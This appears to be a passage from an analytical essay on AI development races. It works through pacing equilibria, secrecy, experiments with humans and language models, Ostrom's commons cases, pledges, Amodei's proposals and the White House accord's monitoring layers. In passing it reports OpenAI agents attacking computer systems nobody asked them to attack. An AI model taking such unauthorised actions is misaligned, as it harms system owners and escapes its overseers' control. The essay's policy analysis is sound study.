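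Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In this model, two firms that start level at the threshold can pace by moving forward with it at speed *g*. By racing together instead, they would add (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of their profits. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more than that, namely (1 − *g*)α, because it gets no matching restraint from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two figures with an average of the hazard that the firms would face if they raced:

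- If the hazard is below the lower figure, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If it is between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above the higher figure, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

(These equilibria are subgame perfect, and each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold.)

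With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the two figures are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race because racing together is more profitable than pacing together, so the equilibrium is not a bad one for them. The model counts a disaster only as lost profits, and the paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the wider harm. Between 0.5 and 1, the situation is something like a stag hunt, since both firms would prefer to pace together but neither can bring that about alone. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier.

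A prisoner's dilemma does not arise here, because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and can do the same. A firm that speeds up first therefore starts a race between them without gaining a head start.

This changes if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each new model stays secret for a fixed time before release, so a firm can build a lead without its rival noticing. As an illustration, suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 beyond the threshold and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is then worth 0.40 and racing together 0.34. A firm that races while its rival paces gets 0.42 if the rival never finds out, but only 0.34 if the rival notices immediately. Secrecy therefore gives each firm a reason to race even though both would do better by pacing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Pacing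 remains an equilibrium for every length of delay only when the hazard is very high.

This is consistent with the 2013 result that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are just before making a single choice, so they can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up, not to reward or punish anyone. In the continuing game, a firm learns what its rival is doing while there is still time to respond, and the expected response discourages cheating. A close rival may therefore tempt a leader to cut corners, but the leader may be less likely to do so if the rival would notice.

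Even in a continuing race, transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is shorter, each firm would like to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When each firm also has moderate doubts about whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop, shortening the delay somewhat can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Shortening the delay further restores that equilibrium.

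### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

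The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players' behaviour did not clearly differ between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10 per cent version later.) The first result fits poorly with equilibrium analysis, because when the researchers considered only four simple strategies, the equilibrium was for both players to be unsafe throughout at 60 per cent and safe throughout at 90.

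The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing that their predictions had failed. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves.

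The experiment also lacked the shared danger that is central to the theoretical models. A setback hurt only the winner, and in each round two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a common disaster. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models in an exploratory study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, and found no common strategy. The language models' average rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for humans.

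## Why do bad equilibria last, and what gets a group out of one?

A bad equilibrium can last even if everyone in it wants to leave, because nobody gains by leaving alone. Two works popularised this idea outside economics: the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

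### Moloch

Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. In the essay, Moloch stands for a kind of competition. Someone competing for something, such as profit, gains an advantage by sacrificing some other value. The others must make the same sacrifice or fall behind. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more and the value is gone.

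One of the essay's examples is a prisoner's dilemma among a thousand fish farms on a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings, including its own, by $1. A filter costs $300 a month and stops a farm's waste completely. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. A farmer who turns his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. He gains the same $299 however many others have already turned theirs off, so the only equilibrium is the one in which every farm pollutes and earns nothing.

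Another example is a country where everybody must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule, but anyone who defies it alone will die. If people stopped expecting each other to enforce it, they could all stop at once, and nobody would want to start again. Unlike the lake, the country has a better equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

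Calling both situations "Moloch" makes it easy to skip working out who the players are and what each would gain by changing. The name also doesn't indicate which remedy to try. The fish farmers need a penalty for polluting, whereas the citizens need only a reason to believe that the others will stop too.

### Inadequate equilibria

Yudkowsky's book is more specific about causes. It describes three reasons why a society might leave an achievable improvement unmade:

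- The people who make the decision would not benefit from the improvement.
- The decision-makers lack information that somebody else has, and cannot tell whom to believe.
- The society is in a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another equilibrium, and no one person or organisation can move it to the better one.

The book's main example of inadequacy concerns infants who could be fed only through a vein. American hospitals gave them a fat emulsion made from soybean oil, which could cause fatal liver damage. A fish-oil product was available in Europe, but American regulators didn't approve it until 2018. The officials and researchers who could have hastened the change had little to gain from it, and most parents had no way of knowing about the alternative. This is not a bad equilibrium in the sense used here, because the decision-makers were not worse off, and the infants who suffered from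 the outcome were not players.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third cause with a caricature of university. He imagines a magical tower that only fairly able and conscientious people can enter, and that takes four years off their lives. Employers cannot measure ability directly, so they prefer applicants who have been inside.

Some invented numbers show why it is hard to stop using the tower. Suppose three quarters of workers are able and produce 100 each, while the rest produce 60 and cannot enter. Competition forces employers to pay workers what they expect them to produce, and entering the tower costs a worker the equivalent of 20. Able workers enter, earn 100 and are left with 80. The others earn 60. If nobody entered, employers could not tell workers apart and would pay everyone the average, 90, so all workers would be better off. (Employers break even either way.)

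An able worker who skips the tower alone looks like someone who could not get in, and earns 60 instead of 80. If only one employer stops asking about the tower and offers 90 to people who have not entered it, that employer attracts workers who produce 60 and loses 30 on each. Neither change works without the other. But if everyone changed together, nobody would want to go back, because an able worker who entered the tower would be left with at most 80 instead of 90. The tower is therefore more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

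People can easily invent a story of this kind about almost any institution they dislike. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem by advising readers to expect no more than two occasions in a lifetime when years of effort would let them substantially improve on their civilisation's existing knowledge. This is sensible advice about confidence, but it does not provide a way to test whether a particular institution is stuck.

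### Groups that escape

Many groups get out of such traps or never fall into them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official could fine offenders and keep half the money. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that the users helped to make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences.

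She also tested the idea in the laboratory with James Walker and Roy Gardner, in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment, which paid a fixed 5 per token, and a shared resource. Putting *X* tokens into the resource returned 23*X* − *X*²/4 in total, which the members shared in proportion to what each had put in. The group did best with *X* = 36. In equilibrium each student would put in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group would get only about 40 per cent of the greatest possible gain from the resource.

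When each student had 25 tokens and could not communicate, groups earned 21 per cent of the possible gain, even less than in equilibrium. One discussion raised this to 55 per cent, and discussion before every round raised it to 73, although nothing bound the students to keep their promises. Students who could pay to fine each other but could not talk reached 37 per cent, and only 9 after subtracting the fines and fees. Groups that could talk once and chose to adopt a system of fines reached 93 per cent, or 90 after those costs. Equilibrium analysis does not explain why unenforceable promises worked so well. The fines seem to have helped mainly when the group had agreed on their purpose.

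Alexander's essay allows for such cases, since it lists coordination among the things that hold Moloch back, along with spare resources, physical limits and competitors' need to please customers or voters. He worries that technology will weaken most of these restraints, and he concludes that only a superintelligent AI with human values could hold Moloch back permanently. Ostrom's evidence does not settle whether he is right. The communities in her book had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended on a local resource and could watch each other use it. They could also learn from small failures, which may not be possible with a technology whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

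### Payoffs, expectations and the future

A law or a penalty changes the payoffs. On the lake, a fine of $300 a month for polluting would make running a filter each farmer's best reply. A voluntary pact would not change the payoffs. In Alexander's story, all but one of the farmers sign one, the holdout earns $300 a month more than the others, and the pact falls apart.

Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation, as the folk theorem implies, if defecting today would bring credible retaliation later.

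In a stag hunt, changing what players expect of each other can be enough to get them out of a bad equilibrium. Inspections can do this, and so can a pledge that binds its signatories only if enough others sign. Suppose ten companies each choose whether to be careful or fast. A fast company gets 2 whatever the others do. A careful one gets 4 if at least eight of the ten are careful, and 0 otherwise. All ten are fast, and a company that switched alone would get 0 instead of 2. Someone then drafts a pledge to be careful that takes effect only if at least eight companies sign.

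If fewer than seven of the others sign, a company gets 2 whether it signs or not. If exactly seven others sign, its own signature raises its payoff from 2 to 4. If more than seven others sign, it gets 4 by signing and could not get more by refusing. Signing therefore never lowers a company's payoff and sometimes raises it, so a company can sign without trusting the others. Nobody signing is still a Nash equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing, but it is not trembling-hand perfect, because signing is better if there is even a tiny chance that exactly seven others will sign.

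The pledge is weaker if a company can get 5 by going fast while at least eight others are careful. Each company would then prefer to be one of the two that don't sign. Requiring all ten signatures removes this incentive, because a refusal cancels the pledge and leaves the refuser with 2 instead of 4. But it also lets any company block the pledge, and a signatory could still get 5 by secretly going fast. The pledge would need a penalty of more than 1, or a way to catch cheats before they gain much.

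### Proposals to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should pace the development of their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

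The first step in his plan was for each leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The evaluators would mainly change what companies can expect of each other, while enforceable limits on the pace of progress would change the payoffs.

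In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. The speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

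A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Amodei argues that good practice can still spread through a "race to the top". He says recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. This would change the payoffs without any law. But the evidence is his own account of recruitment, and a practice that attracts staff and requires little sacrifice is easier to copy than a delay of two or three months.

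The companies' main joint commitment so far does not mention speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

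- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open whether these measures will later become law, but nobody announced any means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, they would need to see what their rivals are doing, but the accord does not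 require anyone to publish audit results. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps (NPR, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three labs to estimate how much such measures could achieve. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The model covers the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets through this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain.

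Suppose that if every lab arrived a month later, the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) would fall by an amount *V*. A lab that delays alone removes only a third of this, because the other two labs create the rest of the danger. The month also costs it 0.25 per cent because its rewards come later and 2.5 per cent because its chance of the prize falls. It accepts the delay only if

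$$\frac{V}{3} \ge 0.25\% + 2.5\%,$$

so *V* must be at least 8.25 per cent. A common rule delays all the labs equally and leaves their chances of the prize unchanged. They would jointly accept the same month if *V* were only 0.25 per cent. The table shows the results.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **All three labs race** | 50% | 75% |
| **One lab adopts the common rule's share alone** | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 57% |
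| **All race, but each spends 25% on safety instead of 5%** | 75% | 54% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under the unlimited common rule. If that rule also required each lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

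If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, it achieves only 27 per cent of the rule's reduction in risk. If one lab made a milder cut, to a research share of 10 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three labs did the same. The accord's audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety, but each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up. In the model, labs that must spend more on safety respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit.

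These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to devote 50 per cent of their computing power to research. The model can therefore show only what follows if labs are racing. With a starting risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain. The 69-month path also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold by the end, which lets labs finish the period while using only a small share of that power for research.

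Each lab in the model also chooses its research share once and cannot respond if another lab speeds up. Gan's claim that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold depends partly on this assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond, pacing can be an equilibrium without a law, although hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain. The case for embedded evaluators is therefore stronger than Gan's figures suggest, if the evaluators can tell rivals that a company has broken a promise to slow down while there is still time to respond.

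### Regulatory capture and China

Critics of Amodei's proposals accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by keeping out smaller competitors. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for the November plan. Amodei answers doubts about the company's motives by pointing to its record, including times when it gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

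Game theory cannot settle this argument, because a company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and a company that wants protection from competition both have good reason to ask for a rule that binds their rivals as well as themselves. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out their customers and everyone else, so a cartel would choose it too. It is more useful to ask whether a rule restricts the leading companies at least as much as newcomers, and whether it limits only risky research or also prices and output.

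The other common objection is that China would not slow down. Trump described the race as one with no "second place" and told reporters that he saw no reason to cooperate much while the United States was ahead, although the two countries had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (NPR). Amodei shares part of the worry, and opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. But he argues that democratic countries can coordinate their pace without giving up their lead.

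How much time this would gain depends on the size of the lead. Gan's main model has no foreign rivals, and its safest path adds more than four years to the takeoff period. If fear of China limited the delay to 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 47 per cent even under the best common rule. A longer delay would probably require an agreement that China also had reason to keep.
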